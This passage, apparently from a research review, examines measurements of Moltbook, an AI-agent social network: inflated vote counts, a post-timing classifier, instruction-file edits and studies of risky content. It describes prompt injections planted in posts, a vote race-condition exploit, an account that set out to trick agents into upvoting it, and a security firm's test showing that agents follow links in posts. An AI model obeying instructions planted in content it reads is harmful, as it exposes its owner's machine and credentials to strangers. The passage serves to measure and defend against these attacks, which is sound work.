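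A worse problem with the upvote figure is that some of the votes can't be real. Price and colleagues recorded one post with 886,840 upvotes, almost five times the number of agents that had ever posted or commented by October. Another 16 posts with no identifiable author had 2,035,507 upvotes between them. Moltbook data saved in *aidaemon 0.2.1*, a software package on Docs.rs, includes a post with 988,163 upvotes and 3 downvotes. An early risk report from Simula cited posts with 65,000 to 315,000 upvotes.

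Later collections cover the same days but contain no counts this high. The highest score in the archive of Gautam and colleagues is 8,014, and the highest upvote count in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues is 7,858. The 1.3 million posts in the second dataset have 3.16 million upvotes in total, and the upvotes on the 16 authorless posts alone would equal almost two thirds of that. Moltbook probably either lowered the counts or deleted the posts after 8 February, but it doesn't seem to have announced a correction.

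Outsiders could have inflated the votes by setting scores through the open database or by voting with mass-registered accounts. The AI Times, a weak source, reports that researchers, including one called SelfOrigin, showed that bots could also exploit a race condition. In this flaw, a server checks whether an agent has already voted and only then records the vote, so many requests that arrive at the same instant all pass the check.

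An account named SelfOrigin published a post announcing that it would trick agents into upvoting it. Spinner and Illingworth's *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* recorded the post with 26,729 upvotes, over three times the later archive's maximum. This doesn't prove that the race condition inflated the count, since agents may have upvoted the post as instructed, but the post is still a useful test case. If it is in the archive with a lower score, Moltbook changed the count. If it is missing, Moltbook may have deleted it. MoltNet's dated history of scores might show the day of the change or deletion.

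Findings based on the early votes need redoing. Price and colleagues found that the top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes, while Zerhoudi and colleagues, with later data, found 43.5%. The earliest quarter of posting agents received a median of 21 upvotes each, and the latest quarter a median of 1. The averages were much further apart, at 1,692 and 1.9. The early agents also had more time to collect votes, so even the gap between the medians may overstate the advantage of arriving first.

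Vote counts from later months look more believable, but they are still weak evidence of approval. The API gives totals without the voters' names, so outsiders can't tell whether 88 votes came from independent agents or from agents with one owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of the 6.7 million comments in their data had no upvotes. Downvotes are almost absent, whereas the same researchers put them at 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit. A post's upvotes have almost no correlation with its length (0.06) and a modest one with its number of comments (0.32). A monitor could reasonably use upvotes to see which posts agents noticed, but shouldn't report them as a measure of what agents liked.

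### Does any of this count as social behaviour?

Zerhoudi and colleagues think that Moltbook looks like a social network but doesn't function as one. Their best evidence comes from the comments on posts. The first comment typically arrives within a minute, and 91.4% of authors never comment in their own threads. A comment shares about 3% of its vocabulary with the post it answers. The paper gives no human figure for comparison, but Holtz found about 4% for random pairs of messages on the site, so a comment seems to have no more in common with its post than with any other message. Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a model trained on human debates, which detected no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases.

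Holtz also points out that heavy tails and short chains of contacts appear in networks that aren't social, so finding them on Moltbook is weak evidence of social life. He leaves open whether agents are producing a hollow imitation of human behaviour or interacting in a way of their own.

The best reply is that collective behaviour doesn't require friendship or even conversation. Biologists study flocks without asking whether the birds have relationships. De Marzo and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on language models follow majorities and connect to whatever is already popular, and they argue that the same mechanisms produce the patterns on Moltbook. Those patterns held for months after the launch, and there was too much activity for people to have plausibly steered each interaction. Hou and Ji are more cautious and call the site a hybrid human–AI system, because owners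 write the prompts and the platform sets the rules.

The sceptics have the better case on relationships, since even the comparison with early Reddit supports them, but their case against collective behaviour is much weaker. Agents that crowd into the same threads can spread a scam or a malicious instruction without holding a conversation, so low reciprocity is no reason to think the site is harmless.

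Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes the more practical test of whether an agent's posts tell us anything about what it does elsewhere. Suppose an agent complains on Moltbook that it hates working on crypto sites. The next day, its owner tells it to make money and suggests either a crypto site or a drop-shipping business. If the complaint makes the agent more likely to choose drop-shipping, the post revealed something real about it, whether or not anyone replied. Testing this would require records from the owner's machine, which a monitor of Moltbook can't see.

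## Can the numbers separate agents' own behaviour from that of their owners and the platform?

Public data can't show whether an agent wrote a given Moltbook post on its own, at its owner's prompting or because of the platform's instructions. Classifying whole accounts by what drives their posts should be easier, but the best-known attempt, based on when they post, has serious flaws. The platform's influence is easier to study because anyone can read its instruction files, though published estimates of the size of that influence are also unreliable.

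### How does the timing method work?

Li starts from the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent. An agent that posts on this timer should do so at fairly even intervals, but the intervals should become uneven if its owner orders posts on a whim. Li measures this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

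Li classes an account as autonomous if the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts (their standard deviation divided by their average) is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1, and as mixed if it is in between. Two accounts might each post five times in 16 hours. If the first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.71 hours, so the coefficient is 0.18 and the account counts as autonomous. If the second leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the average is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.8 hours, so the coefficient is 1.44 and the account counts as human-influenced.

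The method ignores comments, because agents can answer a mention immediately instead of waiting for the timer. It also needs at least five posts per account. In data up to 10 February, 9,838 accounts had enough posts, and Li classed 15.3% of them as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. Another 46,094 accounts had too few posts to classify. The "autonomous" group is about 1,500 accounts, or 2.7% of all accounts that posted or commented in the data.

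### What else makes an account irregular?

Many fully automated accounts post irregularly. The simplest case is a program that has the same chance of posting in every minute, known as a Poisson process. The standard deviation of the gaps between its posts equals their average, so its coefficient of variation is 1, which is Li's threshold for human influence.

A strict timer doesn't guarantee a low coefficient either, because the language model may not produce a post on every visit. If an agent posts on a share *q* of its visits, at random, its coefficient is √(1 − *q*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. The same formula applies if the agent posts on every visit but the monitor captures only a share *q* of the posts.

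The table shows how Li's method would class six accounts that nobody prompts by hand.

| What the automated account does | Coefficient | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 | autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | mixed |
| Posts at random moments | 1.0 | borderline |
| Posts every four hours for two days, then every half hour for five | 1.12 | human-influenced |
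| Writes 20 posts four hours apart, with one 44-hour outage in the middle | 1.46 | human-influenced |
| Posts every half hour, on a laptop that is off for 12 hours a day | 2.35 | human-influenced |

These cases are plausible. Moltbook had its long outage during the weeks Li studied, and on 5 February, also during that period, it changed the heartbeat instruction from every four hours to every 30 minutes. Li's method could have classed an agent as human-influenced because the agent followed its instructions exactly.

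Data from Zerhoudi and colleagues show that irregular timing can come from a script working in bursts. Of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their data, 99 were irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no human could manage by hand. Because the team included comments and chose only very busy accounts, the results don't establish how many of Li's accounts are in the wrong class.

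The team also concluded that the accounts didn't post at random, because the gaps between posts, pooled across all 100 accounts, don't fit a Poisson process. That test is weaker than it looks, since pooled gaps from fast and slow accounts wouldn't fit even if each account posted at random. A quarter of the 545,833 gaps were shorter than one second, which is better evidence.

Humans also influence accounts that post at regular intervals. An owner could schedule the same advertisement every four hours and score a perfect 0. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of Moltbook, points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so even an agent that nobody prompts is following instructions written by a person.

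Many owners also keep editing that script. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of agents that had passed the researchers' test for regular posting. About 94% had changed their agent's setup, and roughly two thirds did so at least weekly. One owner they interviewed had set his agent to write about food affordability, then broadened its subject to finance when it kept responding to the same things. That edit may not have changed the timing of its posts. The survey covered only agents whose posts were unusually distinctive, so these owners aren't typical, but they are the kind whose agents' posts people notice.

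### Do other signals support the classes?

Li's first version, dated 7 February, covered 7,807 accounts and used the regularity of their timing to class 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. X accounts with no followers, which Li treated as disposable, owned 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular ones. Irregular agents also scored higher for promotional language and other signs of prompting. Li took the agreement between these signs and the timing results as evidence that the timing method worked.

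The agreement disappeared in the revision of 12 February, which is the current version. With more data and the new rules, neither the content of the posts nor the type of owner had a significant association with the timing classes. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, both associations were 0.04. Li now calls this independence informative, because each signal may capture a different kind of human involvement. That could be true, but these signals can't test the method if agreement counts for it and disagreement doesn't count against it.

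Other results also changed between versions. In the first, threads started by autonomous agents attracted slightly more comments on average than those started by human-influenced agents (24.8 against 21.8), but in the revision they attracted far fewer (14.7 against 24.3).

Li attributes the smaller autonomous share to the longer period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. The revision also raised the minimum from three posts to five, which probably mattered too. Three posts give only two gaps, and two random gaps are often similar in length by chance. Between 35% and 50% of accounts posting three times at random would fall below 0.5, depending on which standard formula the code uses. With five posts, the figure is still 13% to 20%. Anyone using the method should therefore report accounts with short and long histories separately.

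The biggest gap, which Li acknowledges, is that there were no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous against which to check the classes. Li also warns that errors may remain because of extreme time pressure and heavy reliance on AI tools.

### Does the shutdown prove the method right?

With the other signals gone, Li's main evidence is the site's 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of authors who posted in the first six hours after the shutdown were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

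The 36.9% seems to be left over from the first version. The current paper puts the share of human-influenced accounts at 54.8%, so the difference is 33 percentage points rather than 51.

Thirty-three points would still be a lot, but the outage itself could have produced them. An agent that posted before and after the shutdown has a gap of almost two days in its record, which is enough to move a perfectly regular agent into the human-influenced class, as the table shows. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second. Most of the accounts that came back first had probably posted before the shutdown, so one would expect a high share of them to be irregular.

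The paper also says that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% on 3–6 February, because agents on a timer needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before their owners got involved. This contradicts both the claim that human-operated agents returned first and the paper's account of the key reset.

Even the date of the restart is doubtful. Li reports that the site went down at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, an outage of about 68 hours. If it returned at 13:25 on 2 February, the outage lasted almost exactly 44 hours. The earlier date also fits the data better, since Price and colleagues collected 7,899 posts from 2 February and Li's own data contain comments from that day. If the site did come back on 2 February, Li's "first six hours" began a day late and the accounts active in that period weren't the first to return. Counting posts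 per hour in one of the public archives would show which date is right.

Even without these problems, the experiment would show which owners noticed the outage quickly and reconnected their agents, but an owner can do that and still leave every later post to the agent.

### Did humans start the viral themes?

Li's most quoted finding is that the posts behind Moltbook's fame were overwhelmingly human-driven. To reach it, Li searched for keywords from six themes. For each theme, Li found the first author to use the keywords, looked up that author's timing class and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart. Li counted a theme as "likely human-seeded" if its first author had a coefficient above 1 or if its share of posts fell by more than half.

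- Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts, so Li judged them human-seeded.
- Hostility to humans began with a mixed account (0.88). Li still judged it human-seeded, because its share fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%.
- References to "my human" fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, but Li attributed them to the platform, whose skill file suggests writing about helping "your human".
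- Claims of a secret language fell only from 0.75% to 0.48%, and Li left the cause open.

Li's original abstract traced only three of the four themes to irregular accounts. The fourth depends on the rule about falling shares, which is hard to defend because interest in any novelty fades. The "my human" theme's share also fell by almost three quarters, yet Li did not take this as a sign of prompting.

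The finding that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent rests on only four accounts, because the other two of the six first authors had posted too little to classify. Li's method calls just 15.3% of accounts autonomous, so there is a 51% chance that four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones. The first account to use a keyword also may not be the one that made the theme popular, especially when the keyword is as broad as "existence", which is one of those used for consciousness.

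The decline in crypto posts that Li reports doesn't match other data either. Their share fell by more than half after the restart in Li's data, but the token flood of 9 February, about 356,000 crypto posts, happened during the period Li covers. Li's dataset has 226,938 posts of all kinds for the entire two weeks, so it must be missing most of that flood.

The paper also claims that human influence fades quickly in conversation, with a half-life of 0.58 reply levels. That figure is based mainly on text length. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, the average text shrinks from 119 words in the post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in replies to those. A short reply can still follow the owner's lead, so this decline doesn't establish that human influence fades.

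Humans may well have started most of these themes, but Li's numbers don't settle whether they did. Harlan Stewart traced viral screenshots to marketing accounts, which is better evidence of human involvement than the timing, though his work covers only a few posts.

### Can public data attribute anything?

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that no classifier can tell from public data whether an agent wrote a single post by itself or on its owner's instructions. For any post that an agent wrote by itself, an owner could have privately told an agent to write the same text in the same submolt at the same time, and the two posts would look identical. The paper calls this a conjecture, but it is hard to see a way around it as long as owners' instructions stay private.

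The paper allows one exception. If an agent responds to a news event faster than its owner could have read the news and typed a prompt, the owner probably didn't order that post. A slow response doesn't show whether the owner ordered it. Even a fast one rules out only a prompt typed after the news broke, since the owner may have told the agent weeks earlier to comment on all news about a certain company.

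Writing style is better evidence of which account wrote a post than of who decided what it should say. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a classifier choosing among 50 accounts identified the right author 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% of the time on Reddit. Agents are easy to recognise, perhaps because each one runs on a fixed set of instructions. From a sudden change of style, a monitor could detect that something behind an account had changed, but the cause could be a new model, an edited personality file or a human typing.

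Groups of accounts are easier to characterise. Li found 877 posts on which at least two of the four accounts that had flooded the site in February had commented, typically 12 seconds apart. This is good evidence of coordination, and it doesn't depend on the autonomous and human labels. But the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li concedes is evidence against a single operator.

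10a Labs argues that its findings on malicious posts don't depend on whether a human or an agent wrote the posts, because an instruction to hand over a password is dangerous either way. That is right for estimating what agents are exposed to, but the argument doesn't extend to claims about what agents are inclined to do.

In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for posts from April and May that spoke for AI agents as a group, for example about their rights or the threats they face. Only 26 of the 227 authors in their main sample had written one, and two authors had written 44% of them. A chart of these posts might look like a movement among agents when much of the activity came from two accounts. Cha and Kim add that an owner's prompt or a model's training would produce the same pattern, and that they can't verify that every account is non-human. *Large-Scale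 Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) similarly warns readers to treat its findings as patterns on Moltbook and not as clean evidence about independent agents. Any regular report should include the same warning beside its charts.

### What happens when Moltbook edits its instruction files?

An owner's instructions are private, but Moltbook's instructions are on a public server, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has saved old copies. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 copies from 30 January to 5 March and found six changes. They compared activity in the week before and the week after each change, except for the last, where they had only four days of later data.

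| Change in the files (2026) | Activity before and after | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January: limit on comments | no visible effect | the shutdown |
| 5 February: heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | posts with any comment: 90.1% → 32.0% | token flood of 9 February |
| 8 February: limits on agents in their first 24 hours | first-day actions per new agent: 32.91 → 3.96 (−88%) | token flood of 9 February |
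| 14 February: no crypto promotion in "general" | crypto posts there per day: 24,055 → 4,167 (−83%) | end of the token flood |
| 25 February: puzzle before posting, looser rules on following | posts per day: 12,176 → 31,629 (+160%) | heartbeat rewrite around 1 March |
| Around 1 March: heartbeat file rewritten | posts per day: 33,868 → 17,616 (−48%) | surge after 25 February |

The team concludes that enforced limits change behaviour immediately, while advice has little effect until it becomes a step in the heartbeat checklist. Agents download these files and follow them, so some effect is almost certain, but the effect sizes in the table are less certain.

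The new limits can't explain the 88% drop, although it looks like the clearest result. The limits allowed a new agent three posts and 20 comments on its first day. After the change, new agents still averaged 3.57 posts, so Moltbook can't have been enforcing the post limit strictly. All other actions, mostly comments, fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below the 20 that the rules allowed. More likely, different agents were joining. The many newcomers in the token flood of 9 February had presumably come to claim tokens and had little reason to comment.

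The same flood added hundreds of thousands of posts that hardly anyone answered, which would lower the share of posts with comments regardless of the heartbeat interval. It also inflated the number of posts in the week before the crypto ban. Crypto posts in "general" fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of posts there only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, so total posting there fell by about 80%. The ban may have had a small effect beyond that overall decline.

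For the last two changes, the week after 25 February is nearly the same as the week before the heartbeat rewrite, because the team split the data for the rewrite at 5 March, the date of the first saved copy. The 48% drop is therefore largely the end of the surge shown in the previous row as a 160% rise. Even after the drop, posting was 45% higher than before 25 February. If the rewrite took effect on 1 March, the "before" figure also includes several days under the new file.

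The team attributes the drop to a new line telling agents not to post "just because it's been a while". That line is advice, which the team says agents tend to ignore, yet if the team is right, it caused the largest drop in total posting that they measured. The Passau crawl also missed roughly a third of the site's posts, and a change in how many it missed could look like a change in posting. Repeating the calculation with another archive would be a good first check.

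The saved files aren't a complete record of what Moltbook changed, either. The puzzle first appears in the file of 25 February. But 10.9% of posts in the week before already carried a "failed" verification label, so some kind of check was apparently running before the instructions mentioned it.

A jump in a regular report's charts may result from an edit to the agents' instruction files. Shortening the heartbeat from four hours to 30 minutes lets an agent visit eight times as often, so posting could surge with no change in the models or in what owners want. A monitor should download the instruction files every hour, keep dated copies and mark every edit on its charts. This would cost almost nothing and would have dated the March rewrite to the hour.

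Dated copies still wouldn't separate the effects of changes that happen together. The best solution would be for Moltbook to give a new file to a random half of its agents and compare the two halves. Only Meta can do this. Meta could also send different files to different visitors, so a monitor's copy might not match what other agents received.

### Which data would settle attribution, and who has them?

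The most direct evidence is on the owner's machine, where OpenClaw receives both the timer's signals and the owner's messages. Its records there would show whether a post followed a prompt and what the prompt said. Owners could donate these records, although those who hide that they dictate posts presumably won't. *Behind the Prompt* suggests that platforms could disclose agents' standing instructions, which would partly solve the problem but miss any message an owner sends later.

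The companies that run the language models also receive the text given to the model for each request, and they know which model produced the answer. Outsiders have to rely on what an agent says about itself, and only 1.5% of the profiles in the Passau data name a model. Knowing the model would help a monitor tell whether a change in tone across thousands of accounts followed a model update. But these companies have strong privacy reasons not to share customers' prompts, so a monitor shouldn't expect to get them.

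Moltbook's server logs, which Meta holds, would be the most useful source for a regular report. They should show when each agent downloaded the heartbeat file. If an agent posted half a minute after downloading it, the post very likely came from a scheduled visit. If the agent posted without downloading the file, it is more likely that a prompt or a separate script triggered the post. Meta could publish the monthly share of each kind of post without revealing anyone's prompts.

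Logs can also help identify the software behind a visitor. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test website that recorded how visitors connected, what their requests looked like and how they moved the mouse. Using these traces, a simple classifier distinguished six kinds of AI agent from one another, from humans and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. The method would probably do worse on Moltbook, where agents mostly use the API and have no mouse movements to record. It also can't separate an owner's order from an agent's own choice when both arrive through the same software.

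Signed credentials have a similar limit. A model company could attach a digital signature to each output, which would let any reader check that a particular model had produced the text and that nobody had altered it since. This would expose humans who type posts themselves and pass them off as an agent's, but not an owner who tells the model to repeat a sentence word for word, because that output would also carry a valid signature.

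Researchers can test the timing method without waiting for Meta or the model companies. They could run a few hundred agents of their own, prompt some by hand, leave the rest on timers, and check how often the method classifies them correctly. Li recommends controlled experiments of this kind. Until someone runs one, a monitor should label the classes in its charts "regular" and "irregular" rather than "autonomous" and "human".

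## Which risks have been measured, and how reliable are the rates?

Published rates of risky content on Moltbook run from under 0.01% to 64%, mainly because the studies count different things. The best-supported estimate is that about 1.5% of posts in the first two and a half weeks were openly malicious. Two teams labelled posts separately and got almost the same number, and people checked some of the labels in both studies. Most other rates come from keyword rules that nobody has tested against human readers' judgments. None of the rates measures how often an agent did something harmful after reading a post.

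### What did each study count?

*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026), written for Simula, covered Moltbook's first 72 hours. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched nine days of the Observatory's archive for seven kinds of attack. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade posts on a five-level scale from safe to malicious. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) looked for wording that might prompt another agent to act.

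| What the study counted | Study | Sample (2026) | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 28–31 January | text patterns | 2.6% |
| Prompt injection | Gautam and colleagues | 2,615,098 posts, 27 January – 14 April | text patterns | 0.35% |
| Seven kinds of attack | Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments, 28 January – 5 February | text patterns | 3.3% |
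| Safety-related topics | Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts, same period | keywords | 28.7% |
| Crypto | Riegler and Gautam | as above | text patterns | 19.3% |
| Crypto | Gautam and colleagues | as above | text patterns | 64.1% |
| "Action-inducing" language | Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts, early weeks | word list | 18.4% |
| Toxic, manipulative or malicious | Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, to 31 January | language model | 18.6% |
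| Toxic, manipulative or malicious | 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January – 13 February | language model | 18.3% |
| Toxic, manipulative or malicious | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2,494,810 posts and comments, 27 January – 9 March | similarity to labelled examples | 27.6% |
| Keys, passwords and wallet recovery phrases | Brach and colleagues | 2,663,967 text fields, 27 January – 7 February | text patterns | 0.007% |

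The 28.7% figure is the share of posts that touch on a safety-related subject, including consciousness, ethics and defence against attacks. It is easy to misread because it also counts posts that warn other agents about a scam.

### Why did prompt injection fall from 2.6% to 0.35%?

The share fell mostly because the number of other posts grew. Riegler and Gautam flagged 506 posts in three days, or 169 a day. The later archive has 9,247 flagged posts over 78 days, or 119 a day. Assuming the two reports used similar patterns, the share fell by 86% while the daily number fell by only about 30%. The early sample held less than half of the 44,091 posts the site reported at the time, so the real fall in the daily number may have been larger.

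A regular report should give both the share and the daily number. The share is closer to what an agent browsing the feed would encounter, while the daily number shows how active the attackers are.

Either figure can depend heavily on one person. On 31 January, two accounts that 10a Labs attributes to a single operator published 1,884 posts with the same injection in under four hours. If the archive contains all of these posts and its patterns flagged them, they make up a fifth of the injection posts flagged in 78 days.

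The definition of prompt injection affects the rate even more than the time window does. Zhang and colleagues class only 3.7% of their 15,915 attacks as prompt injection, which would be 0.12% of all posts and comments. They class another 61.5% as "API injection", meaning text that contains commands for the site's API. Gautam and colleagues count such commands as prompt injection. If Zhang and colleagues had done the same, their rate would have been about 2.1%, almost 18 times as high. Their categories are also rather loose, since the paper's first example of a prompt injection is a post reporting a flaw in the voting system.

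### How often is a flagged post really an injection?

When injections are rare, most of the posts that even a good detector flags can be clean. Suppose that 0.35% of posts contain an injection, and that a detector finds all of them but also flags 1% of clean posts. In 100,000 posts, it would flag all 350 with injections and about 997 of the 99,650 clean ones, so only 26% of its 1,347 flags would be right. If it missed some injections, the proportion would be lower still. A report based on the raw count of flags would give a rate of 1.35%, almost four times the true one.

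A monitor that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them. If *q* is the share of posts flagged, *r* is the share of real injections that the detector finds, and *f* is the share of clean posts that it flags by mistake, the true rate is (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). In the example, that is (1.35% − 1%) / (100% − 1%), or about 0.35%.

Nobody has published *r* or *f* for the Moltbook patterns, and Gautam and colleagues say they did no formal evaluation. The patterns flagged only 0.35% of posts in total, so false alarms must be less common than in the example, but they could still make up a large part of the flagged posts.

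The best evidence on the size of this error comes from outside Moltbook. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched web data for typical injection phrases and validated every match, partly by hand. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 (49%) were real injections. The same phrases appear in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Agents on Moltbook often discuss security, so the error rate there may well be similar, which would lower the 0.35% to about 0.17%.

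Missed injections lower the measured rate, and they are much harder to find than false alarms. If the true rate is 0.35% and a detector catches 80% of cases, about one unflagged post in 1,400 contains an injection, so a reviewer would have to read about 14,000 unflagged posts to find ten. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a count of hidden instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, used manual review to remove false alarms, but this couldn't recover injections that the classifiers had missed. The paper also warns that counts from a newer, stricter classifier aren't comparable with its older ones. A monitor that replaces its detector should therefore run the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that the effect of the new detector isn't mistaken for a change in attackers' behavior.

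### Is 18% or 28% of the content harmful?

Three of the studies define toxic, manipulative and malicious content in nearly the same way, so they are a useful test of the labelling method. "Toxic" covers insults and hate speech, "manipulative" covers tactics such as fear appeals and demands for obedience, and "malicious" covers scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse.

| | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | Total |
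|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| 10a Labs | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 27.6% |

The first two totals are close largely by luck, since their toxic and manipulative columns differ. One spam flood probably explains much of the difference. 10a Labs found that a single account published 4,999 near-identical posts, with the slogan "No more humans", in one minute of the hour after 16:00 UTC on 31 January. Jiang and colleagues found that the share of harmful posts peaked in that hour, at 66.7%, and they present the peak as a sign that risk rises when the site is busy. They also mention a cluster of 4,535 near-duplicates, which is probably the same flood. If their model labelled every copy as harmful, the cluster makes up 55% of all the harmful posts in their data, and the harmful share without it is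 9.3%.

10a Labs covered a longer period and five times as many posts, so the flood affects its rate less. If it classed every post from both campaigns it attributes to the same operator as harmful, leaving those posts out would lower its rate from 18.3% to about 15.6%.

The higher Passau figure comes at least partly from the method. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 44,376 labelled posts to place 20 reference points for each of the five levels, then gave each new text the label of the point closest in meaning. "Safe" and "malicious" have 20 points each, although the labelled posts included 32,399 safe ones and only 633 malicious ones, so the method takes no account of how rare malicious posts are. Texts about money are also likely to land near a point that represents scams, even if they aren't scams.

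The results by topic look wrong in this way. Under the Passau labels, 48.5% of economic content is malicious, compared with 6.3% in the data of Jiang and colleagues, and only 0.2% of political content is safe, compared with 39.7%. The Passau sample runs five weeks longer and 84% of it is comments, and scams may well have become more common after January, but it is hard to believe that safe political content almost disappeared.

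### Which labels did people check?

Only Jiang and colleagues publish a figure for how well their labels match human judgement. Two researchers labelled 381 randomly chosen posts. On the first 100, their agreement about toxicity had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rewrote their rules and reached 0.71 on the rest. The language model, GPT-5.2, then matched the human labels 91.86% of the time.

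That is a decent result for the scale as a whole, but it provides very little information about malicious posts, because a sample of 381 contains only about five of them at a rate of 1.4%.

Zerhoudi and colleagues write that two human experts annotated all 44,376 of their example posts. But the posts and labels come from Jiang and colleagues, who report that people labelled only 381 of them and GPT-5.2 labelled the rest. The Passau figure of 27.6% therefore comes from one automatic method trained largely on the output of another, and the Passau team does not report how accurate its own method is. Running that method on the 381 human-labelled posts would quickly show how far to trust the figure.

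Staff at 10a Labs reviewed about 400 posts and revised the model's instructions as they went. They found the labels worked well except for "manipulative", which probably flags too many posts. They published no agreement figure. A security specialist also read the posts flagged as malicious, which should have removed most false alarms, although the second-largest group of malicious posts is called "Civilizational Collapse Prediction Misinformation", which doesn't sound like a security threat.

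The malicious class may also be missing posts. The 1,884 injection posts from 31 January would make up 56% of the class, but its largest group contains only 6%. Either the team removed duplicates before grouping the posts, or the model labelled most of the injection posts as something else. In the second case, the malicious rate could be as high as 2.3%.

The study's much-quoted "74 classes of malicious behavior" (75 in another passage of the paper) come from those same groups, which an algorithm formed by collecting posts with similar meanings. The number of groups depends on the algorithm's settings, so a rise from 74 to 90 next year wouldn't show that attackers had become more inventive. The list is still useful for deciding what to look for.

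The methods sections of the other studies in the first table describe no comparable check by human readers.

### Are crypto posts, scams and manipulation the same problem?

Crypto content grew after the first days, as the token flood of 9 February shows, but the pattern-based rates overstate how much of Moltbook is about crypto. The patterns flag any post that contains, for example, a dollar sign followed by a few capital letters. For almost the same days in January, Riegler and Gautam's patterns flagged 19.3% of posts as crypto, while Jiang and colleagues, who gave each post one main topic, found that all economic content made up 9.0%.

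Most crypto posts aren't scams. Gautam and colleagues flag 1.95% of posts for wording typical of pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a token and then sell it. A post warning readers about such a scheme could easily be flagged too.

The same paper gives each agent a risk score out of 100 and rates 38,029 agents, 30% of those it scored, as high-risk. The threshold is only 35, and an agent can reach 47 by repeating the same crypto post in one submolt, without attacking anybody. The team chose the thresholds by looking at the scores and calls them pragmatic defaults, so a regular report shouldn't present the 30% as the share of agents that are dangerous.

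Post counts also don't show how many accounts are involved. In the 10a Labs data, the largest malicious group is a trading-signal scam with about 207 posts, all from two accounts. Another group, of crypto scam links, has about 112 posts from 112 accounts, which makes it much harder to stop by banning them.

Some figures for manipulation have the opposite weakness, because they rest on very small counts. Riegler and Gautam report that one account produced 86% of manipulation content, or 18 of 21 comments. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* quotes Riegler saying that the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour". He is probably right, given how single-minded the accounts were, but the posts alone can't prove it.

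### How many passwords and keys have agents leaked?

Agents post things that look like passwords and access keys, but no study has confirmed that any of them work. Brach and colleagues found 48 API keys, 140 passwords and seven recovery phrases for crypto wallets in the first 12 days. Zhang and colleagues report 572 matches for API keys in nearly the same period from a much smaller sample, about 60 times as many per post or comment. Brach and colleagues searched for only one key format, so the difference probably comes from the search patterns the two studies used.

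The Passau team also tested what it found. None of the keys for Amazon, Google, GitHub or Stripe worked, nor did any of the 159 different credit card numbers. The team couldn't test the 67 password matches or 13 generic API keys. Some keys were several days old when tested, so their owners may have cancelled them. Others may never have been real, since tutorials often contain made-up keys.

Even if every match were real, posts would have leaked far fewer keys than the 1.5 million tokens that Moltbook's open database exposed in January. A monitor should still look for leaked keys, because one working key can be expensive for its owner. It should report tested keys separately from text that only resembles a key.

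### Do agents act on what they read?

A malicious post does no harm until an agent acts on it, and a count of posts can't show whether any agent did. Manik and Wang had no data on whether agents carried out instructions, and 10a Labs did not try to measure compromised machines.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes the most direct test so far. Researchers at the security firm published posts linking to a harmless page they controlled and logged the visits. In less than a week, they recorded over 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Other agents republished versions of the posts.

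This shows that strangers can use Moltbook posts to make agents act outside Moltbook, on machines all over the world, which a count of suspicious posts could not have shown.

The number is less certain. Several agents can share one address, and a single agent can use several, so the number of addresses can differ from the number of agents. Zenity says it recorded only agents, but doesn't explain how it excluded people and ordinary web crawlers. It calls its result a lower bound because new posts disappeared from view within minutes. The response rate is also unknown, because only Moltbook's server logs could show how many agents read the posts and ignored the link.

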